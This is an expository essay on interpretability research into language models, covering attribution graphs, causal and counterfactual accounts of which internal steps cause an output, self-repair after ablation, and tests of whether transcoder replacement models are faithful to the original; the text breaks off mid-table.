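Lipton proposes that we explain why one thing happened rather than another (the foil) by finding a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. If only Smith had untreated syphilis, this explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a late effect of the disease. Lipton admits that the idea works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare, and that it is less clear how it applies to why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell. Logits partly avoid this difficulty because the model calculated both in the same run,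 even though it produced only one answer, so every edge into "Austin" can be compared with an actual edge into "Sacramento".

We can also ask why two runs gave different outputs. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) distinguishes "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is a hypothetical alternative, from "Why P but Q?", where P and Q both occurred, but in different situations. For example, we can ask why the model answered "Austin" for Dallas but "Sacramento" for Oakland, which requires two graphs. The "capital" features appear in both graphs, so they can't explain the difference, but the Texas and California features can. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with the California ones, which directly tests this explanation.

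### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on this philosophical literature to define what counts as a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability. It has to meet four conditions:

- It is model-level, meaning that it explains the network itself and not the system around it, such as the method for choosing a token from the probabilities.
- It is ontic, meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the model.
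- It is causal-mechanistic, meaning that it gives a continuous chain from cause to effect with no unexplained gaps.
- It is falsifiable, meaning that it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

An attribution graph clearly explains the network itself, and interventions can prove it wrong. The other two conditions are harder to meet. The graph's features belong to a transcoder that researchers trained to imitate the model, so we need evidence that they correspond to something in the model. The causal chain also stops at every error node and at the fixed attention patterns. I think few published graphs would meet all the conditions if we applied them strictly.

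The printout meets all four, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge. They call it valid but not good, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

### A definition of faithfulness and a trivial way to satisfy it

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want an explanation to go through the same steps as the model. They distinguish this from behavioural faithfulness, which only requires the same outputs. By their definition, an explanation E is explanatorily faithful to a model M over a set of inputs D to the extent that

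sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer i, for inputs in D

where sᵢ are the intermediate activations according to E and xᵢ are those of M. The target is an idealised explanation in terms of the model's own learned structures. They argue that only one such explanation exists, which others dispute.

The local replacement model satisfies this definition trivially. If D contains only the Dallas prompt, the error terms make all intermediate activations match exactly, however bad the transcoder is. Even an attribution graph with no features would get a perfect score.

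Including more prompts in D doesn't necessarily help, because researchers build a new local replacement model for each prompt, with new error terms. These terms come from the same activations they are supposed to match. We could add a rule that an explanation must produce its activations without access to the model's own activations on that input. This rule would exclude the error terms and leave the ordinary replacement model, which doesn't satisfy the definition automatically.

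Even then, matching activations wouldn't prove the explanation and the model take the same steps. Suppose a unit in the model switches on only when two inputs are both on, but our explanation treats it as a copy of the first input. If both inputs are on for every prompt in D, the activations always match. We would see the mistake only if we switched off the second input and left the first on. Elsewhere in the paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require the explanation's causal structure to be faithful to the model's, which makes interventions part of the test.

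They also argue that it would be a remarkable coincidence for an explanation to predict the activations at each layer and yet have nothing to do with how the model works. This is a good argument for a replacement model that predicts well, but not for the local replacement model, whose values match because they were copied.

### Choosing between valid explanations

The companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, turns to the question of which valid explanation we should prefer. In it, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) collect "explanatory virtues", properties that they take to be signs of truth, from several philosophical traditions. They consider three to be the most important for choosing between explanations:

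- Simplicity, which one can measure by the length of the explanation in bits, among other ways.
- Fruitfulness, which is the probability that the explanation gives to data that weren't available when someone devised it.
- Being hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation has this virtue if no small edit would increase log P(data | E) − k(E), where k is a measure of complexity.

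Another virtue, co-explanation, measures how well an explanation connects several observations:

co-explanation = log [P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E))]

Suppose an explanation gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5. If it treats them as independent, their joint probability is 0.25 and its co-explanation is log 1 = 0. If it treats both answers as depending on the same mechanism, so that they occur together or not at all, their joint probability is 0.5 and its co-explanation is log 2.

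The printout does well on accuracy, precision and consistency. Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge that it fails on the three most important virtues, and also on co-explanation, because it treats every input separately.

The two researchers also rate existing methods, based on their own judgement rather than an experiment. Clustering inputs or activations simplifies the description but doesn't identify causes. Sparse autoencoders give accurate and fairly simple descriptions, but researchers can keep adding features without a clear reason, so the result may be easy to vary. Circuits are causal and testable, but researchers usually study each one in isolation and rarely connect it to general principles. The two are most optimistic about compact proofs, which use an explanation to prove a minimum level of accuracy for the model. A better explanation gives a tighter bound or a shorter proof. Nobody yet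 knows how to get informative bounds this way for much larger models.

Attribution graphs combine sparse features with circuits and probably share the weaknesses of both. The same features recur in graphs for different prompts, which could allow some co-explanation, but each graph has its own edges. There is some evidence that the feature labels are hard to vary. Birardi and Paulo's attempts to steer the model to "Austin" all failed after they shuffled the human labels. This experiment tests whether the labels are matched to the right features, but not whether the edges are right.

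I am less convinced that simplicity is a sign of truth here. Some philosophers regard it only as a reason to use a theory, not to believe it, and training doesn't obviously favour computations that are simple for people to describe. If the simplest graph for a prompt leaves out a messy shortcut that the model used, preferring that graph would mislead us.

### Feeling that one understands

A simple graph with English labels can produce a strong feeling of understanding. Hempel and Oppenheim distinguished this feeling from understanding in the theoretical sense, and argued that familiar ideas are neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. In their example of a town after a long period of heavy bombing, we can easily empathise with people whose morale has collapsed, but we would find it just as natural if they had become defiant, so our empathy doesn't explain why their morale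 collapsed.

Readers of attribution graphs can make the same mistake. Lindsey and colleagues guess that the late feature that makes "Austin" less likely regulates the model's confidence, which sounds plausible. But readers would have been no more puzzled if the feature had made "Austin" more likely. Turning the guess into an explanation would take further experiments.

People who are experienced with these tools can feel they understand a feature when they don't. Ameisen and colleagues had given addition features wrong labels that fitted well enough with the text passages they had looked at. They found the mistakes only when they plotted all 10,000 sums.

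An experiment could measure more directly the difference between feeling that one understands an output and understanding it. Some readers would get the real graph for a prompt, and others a decoy, such as the same graph with its labels shuffled or its edges rewired. All of them would rate how well they understood the output, then predict the results of interventions not used to make the graph. If the decoys got equally high ratings, the feeling of understanding would not be evidence of actual understanding. If readers of the real graph made better predictions, they would have learned something about the model. A third group should see only the prompt, because anyone who knows some geography can guess that replacing Texas with California will produce "Sacramento". The best test cases would be interventions for which the graph implies a result that this third group wouldn't expect.

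### The resulting criteria

Taken together, these accounts yield eight criteria for an explanation of a single output:

1. **Contrast:** It specifies which alternative it compares the output with.
2. **Real causes:** Everything it cites as a cause had an effect on that contrast in the original model.
3. **Faithfulness:** Its steps match those of the model, also under interventions, without copying the model's activations.
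4. **Completeness:** The output follows from the causes it cites, and it states how much of the contrast they leave unexplained.
5. **Selection:** It leaves out whatever made no difference.
6. **Level of description:** Its parts are large enough for a person to follow and fine enough to answer the question.
7. **Resistance to variation:** Changing its parts, labels or connections makes it fit the evidence worse.
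8. **Prediction:** People who have it can predict the results of new changes better than people who don't.

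## What it means for an internal step to cause the output

The second criterion asks for real causes, meaning steps that had an effect on the output in the original model. The edges of an attribution graph seem to be exactly that, and Lindsey and colleagues describe them as "causal interactions" between features. But an edge is only a product, the source's activation times a weight. When we say that a step caused an output, we could mean any of three things:

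- Contribution: the step added something to the sum that produced the output.
- Dependence: the output would have been different without the step.
- Sufficiency: this step would have produced the same output without the others.

Suppose that two paths feed the logit of "Austin" and that the next-best token has a logit of 2.0. The model answers "Austin" if the two paths together add more than that. The numbers are invented:

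| The paths add | Path in question | Logit without it | Logit with it alone | Answer depends on it | Enough on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 and 3.0 | either | 3.0 | 3.0 | no | yes |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | either | 1.5 | 1.5 | yes | no |
| 3.0 and 0.5 | the first | 0.5 | 3.0 | yes | yes |
| 3.0 and 0.5 | the second | 3.0 | 0.5 | no | no |

Every path in the table contributes to the answer, but we can't conclude from this that the answer depends on the path or that the path alone would have been enough to produce it. An answer can also depend on a step that has no edge in the graph, such as a feature that affects only where an attention head attends.

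For the value of the logit, as opposed to the answer, contribution and dependence are the same, because removing a path lowers the logit by exactly what the path added. This holds only if nothing else in the model responds to the removal.

### When a backup takes over

Suppose now that path B adds 3.0 only when path A is missing. In the actual run, A adds 3.0 and B adds nothing. If we remove A, B adds 3.0 instead, so the model still outputs "Austin". The removal test therefore implies that A did not cause the answer, even though only A contributed to it.

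Philosophers call this pre-emption. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies their standard example to neural networks. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. If Suzy's rock gets there first, it shatters the bottle and pre-empts Billy's. If both rocks hit at once and either alone would have shattered it, the outcome is overdetermined, like the answer in the first row of the table. Either way, the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw.

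These cases are a problem for the theory that David Lewis published in 1973, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* describes as the best known of its kind. For Lewis, one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. He also counted a chain of such dependences as causation, which solves the problem for some backups. Suppose path A works through an intermediate feature and has already suppressed B when that feature becomes active. The answer then depends on the intermediate feature, which depends on A, so Lewis's theory counts A as a cause.

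But defining causation by chains of dependence counts too many things as causes, because the last step in a chain may not depend on the first. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Mueller expects most chains in neural networks to have the same problem, because many other units feed into each step. Strong edges from "Dallas" to Texas and from Texas to "Austin" therefore don't establish that the answer depended on "Dallas". Lewis later revised his theory because of doubts about how it handled pre-emption.

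Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a different solution in *Causes and Explanations*, first published in 2001. They test for dependence in an altered version of the situation, where some other variables are no longer free to respond. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified this by requiring that these variables keep the values they actually had. In the notation of *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why* (2024), M is a causal model and u is the context, which for us are the language model and the prompt. X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

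1. X = x and φ both occurred.
2. There is a set W of other variables, with actual values w*, and an alternative value x′ for X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w*] ¬φ. In words, φ fails if we change X to x′ while holding W at its actual values.
3. X is minimal, so no smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The set W can be empty, so anything that passes the ordinary removal test still counts as a cause.

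In the circuit with the backup, let X be path A and let W contain path B, which added 0 in the actual run. If we remove A and hold B at 0, the logit of "Austin" drops to 0 and the answer changes, so path A is an actual cause.

Applying the definition to the table also gives reasonable results. With two paths of 1.5, each is a cause. With two paths of 3.0, removing either one while holding the other fixed leaves the answer unchanged, but removing both changes it, so the two together form a single cause and each is part of it. With paths of 3.0 and 0.5, the first is a cause and the second is neither a cause nor part of one, since adding it to the first would violate the minimality condition. A path can therefore contribute to the logit of "Austin" without being a cause of the answer.

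### Self-repair in language models

Language models compensate when researchers remove parts of them. In a 2022 study of GPT-2 Small on sentences about indirect objects, researchers removed the attention heads that copy the right name to the end, and other heads took over some of the copying.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured such compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they compared the direct and total effects on the answer's logit of replacing the layer's output. The direct effect is the change when they hold all other layers at their original outputs. The total effect is the change when they let the later layers recompute their outputs.

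For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although we would expect it to be larger because the damage can spread. In one example, after the output of attention layer 18 was replaced, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Some late MLP layers that had been lowering the logit of the answer also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

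A later component can compensate for the removal of an earlier one in two ways. In the first, the later component contributes more to the output. In the second, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, the later component normally cancels part of the earlier one's effect, and has less to cancel when the earlier one is gone. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example of erasure in which one component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first component removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, even though no backup has replaced that component. Its direct contribution was x and its net effect was 0.3x, and both figures are correct.

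Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads in several models on ordinary text, and defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Researchers found self-repair for many heads in the later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

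Some of this repair doesn't come from any component responding. The model divides the final residual vector by a number S proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so S falls to a smaller value S′, and this raises all the existing logits in proportion. If no other component changes, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

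Suppose the logit is 15 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing a head that adds 0.5 then changes the logit by 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found compensation in runs where nobody had removed anything. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, they compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show the pattern.

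To test whether the second layer was responding to the first, they changed the strength of the first layer's output. Doubling it made the second layer oppose it more. When they removed it, the second layer often added to the direction of the missing output, most strongly in early layers. In some directions, the second layer subtracted about one unit for every unit the first had added, while in others it added about half a unit more. A contribution in one of the cancelled directions may have no lasting effect unless another component uses it before the second layer removes it.

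Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation is not an emergency response at all. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. Each statement had a partner of the opposite truth value. They set these core neurons to a range of values, measured by a dose λ. At λ = 1 a neuron has its original activation, at λ = −1 it has its activation on the partner statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. They then measured how much each later unit supported the original answer. The result was close to a straight line:

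support(λ) = own + γλ

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units and found that 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. Of these slopes, 52 were negative. They call the units with negative slopes counterweights, because these units push against the core neurons even in a normal run. Lines fitted to three doses predicted each unit's support at two new doses with a median error of 9% of the unit's range. If a unit were a reserve that switches on after damage, its support would instead stay flat at first and then rise.

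Suppose a counterweight has own = 0.2 and γ = −0.5. Its support is −0.3 in the normal run and 0.2 without the core signal. Someone who compared only these two runs could easily conclude that a dormant backup had switched on.

The evidence comes from a single task, and the researchers selected units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth. They also tested ten heads in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. The seven that followed the straight line were all counterweights. Mueller classified these backup heads and the Hydra effect as pre-emption, but on Ahmad and colleagues' account they look more like erasure.

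I don't think this settles what the backup heads do. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the input that the main name-copying heads normally receive, the backup heads copied names too, so they evidently can do the job. Both results make sense if the main heads' output suppresses the backup heads in proportion to its strength.

The distinction matters for attribution graphs because a graph can show erasure. If the component that subtracts 0.7x is an active feature, the graph has a positive edge from the first component to the logit and a negative path through the second. Their sum is the net effect, 0.3x. But a dormant backup has no node, and rescaling doesn't appear because the local replacement model fixes the normalisation denominators.

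### Michael Jordan and basketball

Ameisen and colleagues studied how their 18-layer model completes the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model gives "basketball" a probability of 65%, and two parallel paths contribute to this output. One path starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and activates features that promote sports in general, including basketball and football. The other starts from features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities and activates features related to basketball, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Both groups of early features also have direct edges to "basketball".

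When the researchers suppressed either the sport features or the Jordan features, the logit of "basketball" changed a lot, while the other group of features changed comparatively little. So the logit depends on both paths, which run in parallel, and neither seems to be a strong backup for the other.

I think we need both paths to explain why the model's output was "basketball" at all. The sport path promotes sports over other words but doesn't select one, and the Jordan path selects basketball among them. The Jordan path is most of the explanation for why the output was "basketball" and not "football", because the sport path promotes both words. We could say that neither path explains the output only if we required each path to be enough on its own. The published experiments don't test whether either path is enough alone, because they suppress one path and leave everything else in place.

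The interventions also leave some doubt about whether the output depends on the Jordan features. We can't tell from a large drop in the logit whether "basketball" would still have been the most likely word. Ameisen and colleagues also keep the attention patterns fixed during their interventions. If suppressing the Jordan features would normally make some head attend elsewhere and recover the information, the experiment couldn't detect this. This is a real possibility, because the backups in the indirect-object task are attention heads.

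The size of an intervention matters too. Ahmad and colleagues show that setting a neuron to zero can do much more than remove its signal. If its activation is 5 on one statement and 3 on the partner, the neutral value is 4, and zero corresponds to a dose of −4, whereas a full reversal is only −1. Zero is a more natural choice for transcoder features, because most are inactive on most inputs. But Ameisen and colleagues often set features to the opposite of their original value, which tests the effect on the output of pushing against a step, not just removing it.

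### Does a cause have to be necessary?

Ameisen and colleagues don't require the mechanisms in their graphs to be necessary for the output. They reason that a mechanism may be important to identify even if the model would produce the same output without it, especially when several mechanisms work in parallel, as they often do.

The case with two paths of 3.0 tests this argument better than the basketball prompt, where both paths pass the removal test, at least for the logit. If we required the answer to depend on each path, we would delete both and have no explanation left. In the backup circuit, we would delete the only path that did anything. So Ameisen and colleagues are right to reject strict necessity.

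But their reason doesn't justify counting every contributor as a cause. In the last row of the table, the path that added 0.5 also worked in parallel with another, and the answer didn't need it in any sense. Halpern's definition counts both strong paths and the path with the backup as causes, but not this weak one. I would therefore replace necessity with the requirement that a step be an actual cause of the chosen contrast, or part of one.

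Testing this takes more than one removal. For two paths A and B, we can measure the logit in four runs and calculate

interaction = both − without A − without B + without either

With two paths that each add 3.0, the interaction is 6 − 3 − 3 + 0 = 0. Removing either path lowers the logit by 3.0, but the answer doesn't change until we remove both. For the circuit with the backup, the interaction is 3 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −3. It is negative because the paths can replace each other, which we couldn't tell from either single removal. The same pattern can occur when a later feature is already close to its maximum, because a second input then adds little to it.

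Mueller argues that methods which remove one component at a time will systematically miss such causes. He also concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Causes in these models usually add up, he says, so each has a measurable effect. This is a good reason to measure logits as well as answers, but it gives less assurance that backups will be found. Searching for backups soon requires many tests, since a diagram with 20 groups of features has 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations.

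Mueller recommends activating components as well as removing them, to find those that can produce a behaviour even when the behaviour doesn't depend on them. The swap from Texas to California was an activation experiment on the Dallas prompt. But such an experiment only shows that a step can produce an output, and a backup component that was inactive in the original run would also pass this test.

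A stricter focus on dependence has another drawback. Many methods keep only components whose removal changes the output, and they can miss the causes of those components. Mueller shows this in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists contained a feature for the next item in a sequence, with nothing leading into it. When he traced the causes of that feature instead of the causes of the output, he found features for particular numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing sequences. Attribution graphs are designed to trace causes step by step in this way.

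An attribution graph can establish contribution without further experiments, but only within the local replacement model and with its attention patterns fixed. It can only predict dependence. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. The graph is therefore a useful guide to which steps matter, but we still have to intervene to find out whether a particular output depends on a particular step.

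Testing whether the chosen steps are sufficient requires a different experiment, in which we keep those steps and replace everything else. Pruning the graph alone doesn't test this. We also have to say what we replace everything else with, since zeros, average activations and activations from another prompt can give different results.

To test whether a step is an actual cause, we would remove it while holding its possible substitutes at their original values. The graph helps us design this experiment by showing which nodes lie on the path from that step to the output and must be free to change. We can hold all other features fixed, including the inactive ones. If the answer changes only when we hold them fixed, the step caused the answer and the model had a backup.

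## Faithfulness: whether the graph describes the original model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which is a different network from the original model. The replacement model matches the original's logits on the prompt by construction, so experiments that test faithfulness have to take place in the original model.

A replacement model is mechanistically faithful to the extent that it reaches its outputs by the same steps as the original model. Two programs can sort any list into the same order even though one repeatedly swaps neighbouring entries and the other sorts each half and merges them. Comparing the sorted lists wouldn't reveal the difference, but changing an entry halfway through might. Ameisen and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness by changing the internal activations of both models and comparing how they respond.

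Studies commonly check only the replacement model's outputs. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) compared circuits in models of four sizes and found one kind of circuit missing in the smallest. The replacement for that model agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens, and the paper concludes that a poor replacement can't explain the missing circuit. High agreement makes it unlikely that the transcoders are simply inaccurate. But they could still produce the same tokens as the original while merging or skipping steps, which would also make a circuit disappear.

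*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes between how well a transcoder reconstructs each layer's output and how well the whole replacement model approximates the original. It adds that a perturbation should have the same effect in both models, which neither measure tests.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the Dallas graph as a hypothesis that became a finding only through interventions. Those experiments used features from the transcoder, but the original model produced the answer "Sacramento". If the transcoder had misrepresented the computation, we would expect some of the predicted effects to be missing.

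### Swapping activations between runs

Researchers had formal tests for such claims before attribution graphs existed. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, start from a simple causal model of what the network might be doing and match each of its variables to a location in the network. In their example, the hypothesis is that a network that adds three numbers first computes x + y, stores this sum at some location, and then adds z.

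They test this with an interchange intervention, which runs the network on one input but replaces the activations at one location with those from a second input. If the first input is (1, 2, 3) and the second is (4, 5, 6), the hypothesis predicts an output of 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the location stored only x, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. When such predictions hold for all pairs of inputs and all variables, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network.

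A later paper, *Causal Abstraction* (2023), extends the method to variables spread over many neurons. The extended method translates the activations into new coordinates, makes the swap there and translates them back. The swap from Texas to California was similar to an interchange intervention, except that the researchers chose how strongly to activate the California features.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) instead tests a hypothesis by making changes that should not matter if it is true. Suppose the hypothesis is that a unit only checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. Its activations on (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) should then be interchangeable, because both inputs start with a number greater than 3. Causal scrubbing makes many such swaps at once. It also replaces every activation that is unimportant according to the hypothesis with one from a random input.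 If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

Redwood Research applied this to a two-layer model's ability to continue repeated text, which many people thought had a simple mechanism. A simple hypothesis preserved only 35% of the model's performance. Letting information flow through several additional routes raised the figure to 86%.

A high causal scrubbing score doesn't prove a hypothesis. If two properties always occur together in the data, the swaps can't distinguish them. A hypothesis can also score too well by leaving out a circuit that works against the behaviour. One of the method's developers later wrote that, as far as they could tell, nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy. They also wrote that causal scrubbing was one reason their group stopped working on interpretability.

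Both methods need a dataset and a hypothesis about what each part computes on it. An attribution graph covers only one prompt, and nobody has a hypothesis about most of its edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore change features while the model runs on that prompt and compare the results with the graph.

### What an intervention can confirm

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder writes to many layers, which makes it awkward to change. The obvious method, adding a multiple of the feature's decoder vector at each layer while running the original model, can count an effect twice. If the output of layer 2 affects the output of layer 3 in the original model, changing layer 2 already changes layer 3, and adding the feature's vector for layer 3 changes it again.

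Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They take the MLP outputs y(ℓ) from the unchanged run and calculate new ones for a range of layers:

y′(ℓ) = y(ℓ) + (M − 1) · a · d(ℓ)

Here, a is the feature's activation, d(ℓ) is its decoder vector for layer ℓ, and M is the factor that multiplies the activation. M = 0 removes the feature's contribution and M = −1 reverses it. The intervention holds the MLP outputs at these values throughout the range. In later layers, the original MLPs run normally on the changed inputs, but the attention patterns stay fixed.

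But this method confirms some edges almost automatically. Suppose that, according to the graph, feature A activates feature B, B activates C, and C raises the logit of a token. If the range ends where B reads its input, multiplying A's activation by M changes B's input by exactly (M − 1) times the edge from A to B. The original MLPs don't affect this change. The experiment inserts A's decoder vectors and then measures B with the transcoder's encoder vector, so the result would be the same even if the original model had no step from A to B.

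Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that direct effects are "nearly forced to be confirmed". The real test is whether C and the token also change as expected, because those changes depend on how the original MLPs respond. For the same reason, when researchers inhibit the Dallas features, the change in the model's answer is stronger evidence than the weakening of the Texas features.

The result also depends on where the range ends. If A is in layer 1 and the range covers layers 1 to 5, a feature in layer 3 may respond to the change, but it can't affect the MLP outputs of layers 4 and 5, because the experiment fixes them. A longer range includes more of what A writes but suppresses more of the consequences. If the range covered every layer, no MLP could respond.

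This makes it possible to test finer predictions. On the acronym prompt, the features for "Analytics" raise the logit of "DAG" mostly through features like "say DAG" in layers 13 and later. Inhibiting the "Analytics" features should therefore have less effect if the range extends far enough to stop those later features from responding. In most of their case studies, however, Ameisen and colleagues tried several ranges and used the one with the largest effect, which makes the graph easier to confirm.

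Another method, iterative patching, lets the transcoder's features respond within the range. This captures more of the consequences, but only as the replacement model computes them. Errors can also build up as the transcoder repeatedly encodes and decodes the activations.

### Pushing past zero

Removing a feature's contribution often isn't enough to change the output. On the acronym prompt, even reversing the "say _A" group changed the logit of "DAG" only slightly, and the researchers needed M = −5 to get a clear effect. This group has one feature, compared with six in "say D_". To activate features that were absent from a run, the researchers often used activations well above the features' typical values.

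Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their interventions capture mechanisms incompletely, even when the features have the roles that the graph shows. This is plausible because constrained patching blocks some of a feature's effects, and the error terms may carry some of the same information. But a feature may also matter less than the graph suggests. Changing its activation from a to −5a alters the residual stream by six times the feature's original contribution, so the effect may be weak evidence of what the feature did in the actual run.

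### Predicted and measured effects

Some tests leave researchers less room to choose favourable features, layers and strengths. In one, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph on 20 prompts and measured how much each later feature changed relative to its original activation. The rank correlation between influence in the graph and the effects of ablation was 0.72.

A rank (Spearman) correlation compares only the order of the effects, so it doesn't show whether they had the predicted size. A value of 0.72 means that pairs of features with more influence in the graph usually had larger effects in the original model. The test also ignored the sign of the effects, so a feature that inhibited another would have counted as a success even if the graph predicted that it would excite it. Because the researchers used constrained patching over a range of three layers, some of the agreement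 probably comes from direct effects that were nearly certain to appear.

*DifFRACT* reports a similar test from June 2026 on the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. From each of 86 graphs, the researchers took the 30 feature nodes with the most influence on other features. They ablated each node in turn and measured the change in the inputs of the other 29, which gives 870 ordered pairs per graph. They used the original model because the local replacement model would match the graph by definition. Each ablation changed one MLP output at one position, and the rest of the model, including its attention, then ran as usual.

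| Type of target feature | Graphs | Mean rank correlation | Range across graphs | Mean linear correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| image | 51 | 0.68 | 0.35 to 0.90 | 0.77 |
| text | 35 | 0.55 | 0.32 to 0.73 | 0.74 |

The linear correlation is higher because it depends mostly on a few pairs with very strong effects, which the graphs predict well. The graphs are worse at ordering the weaker effects. Among pairs with similar predicted influence, the actual effects can differ by a factor of ten.

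The result for image features is close to the 0.72 for the language model, but the two tests differ too much for a precise comparison. *DifFRACT* used per-layer transcoders and only the most influential features, and its targets came from the paper's own case studies. For explaining a single output, the range across graphs matters more than the average. The average correlation is 0.68, but an individual graph can have a correlation of 0.35, and its user wouldn't know this without doing the ablations.

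Ameisen and colleagues also tested the local replacement model as a whole. They perturbed it and the original model in the same way at one token position, then compared how the activations changed in later layers. If δ is the change in the original and δ′ the change in the replacement, we can write the two measures as

cosine similarity = (δ · δ′) / (‖δ‖ ‖δ′‖)

normalised error = ‖δ − δ′‖² / ‖δ‖²

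One layer after the perturbation, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees) and the error was about 0.4. These figures are consistent, since two changes of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have an error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. A replacement that didn't respond to the perturbation would have an error of 1.

As the discrepancies compound over later layers, the direction of the change gradually becomes less accurate, and its size can become very inaccurate. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalisation denominators cause the errors in size. After a perturbation, the original model rescales the residual vector by its new length, whereas the local replacement model still uses the old length.

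Larger transcoders were slightly worse at predicting the direction of the changes and made larger errors in predicting how large the changes were. Per-layer transcoders predicted direction about as well. Their error was lower after one layer but grew slightly faster after that.

This seems at odds with the case studies, where interventions usually had the expected effects. But those interventions changed whole groups of features at once, and Ameisen and colleagues call this validation "very coarse". A graph could pass such tests and still be wrong about many individual edges, especially if they belong to a mechanism that runs through many layers.

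### Memorising what the model computes

Toy models can show how a replacement goes wrong, because we know how the original works. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) uses a layer that computes the absolute value of every number in its input:

yᵢ = |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Each output depends on only one input. In the training data, each input is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns the right features, one for positive and one for negative values of each input.

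Olah then included the same data point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), many times, so that it made up about 5% of the data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detects p and outputs p:

contribution to y = p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

where λ and b are constants. The features for the first three numbers also changed, so that they no longer respond to p. The original layer doesn't treat p differently from any other input, so the transcoder has memorised something that the original has not.

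Here is an exaggerated version with invented values. Let λ = 1 and b = 2, and consider only the first three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃. Suppose the feature for positive values of x₁ has become ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), and the features for x₂ and x₃ have changed in the same way.

| Input | Active features | Transcoder's output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | memorising feature | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
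| (1, 0, 0) | feature for x₁ | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | none | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |

The transcoder now uses one active feature for p instead of three, which lowers its sparsity loss. It makes a large error on (1, 1, 0), but this has little effect on training if such inputs are rare.

An attribution graph for p would be wrong even though the output is right. It would show all three inputs contributing equally to y₁ through the memorising feature, but in the original layer y₁ depends only on x₁.

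Olah found that such features appear only when a data point is repeated and a penalty favours sparsity. They aren't always a mistake, because language models probably do memorise some texts. But if an attribution graph contains a feature for one famous sentence, we can't tell from the graph whether the model memorised the sentence or only the transcoder did.

A transcoder can diverge only so far from the model, because it has to predict the model's activations at each layer using only one nonlinear step. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably force them to be the same algorithm. This is a good reason to trust transcoders more than a network trained only to match the final output. But a transcoder can still go wrong within a single step, as the absolute-value example shows.

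### Matching the response to small changes

In the invented example, raising x₁ slightly from p would expose the mistake. If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.1, only y₁ should change, but the memorising feature raises all three outputs to 1.1. The Jacobian, the matrix of these rates of change, is therefore different for the two:

| | Rates of change at p |
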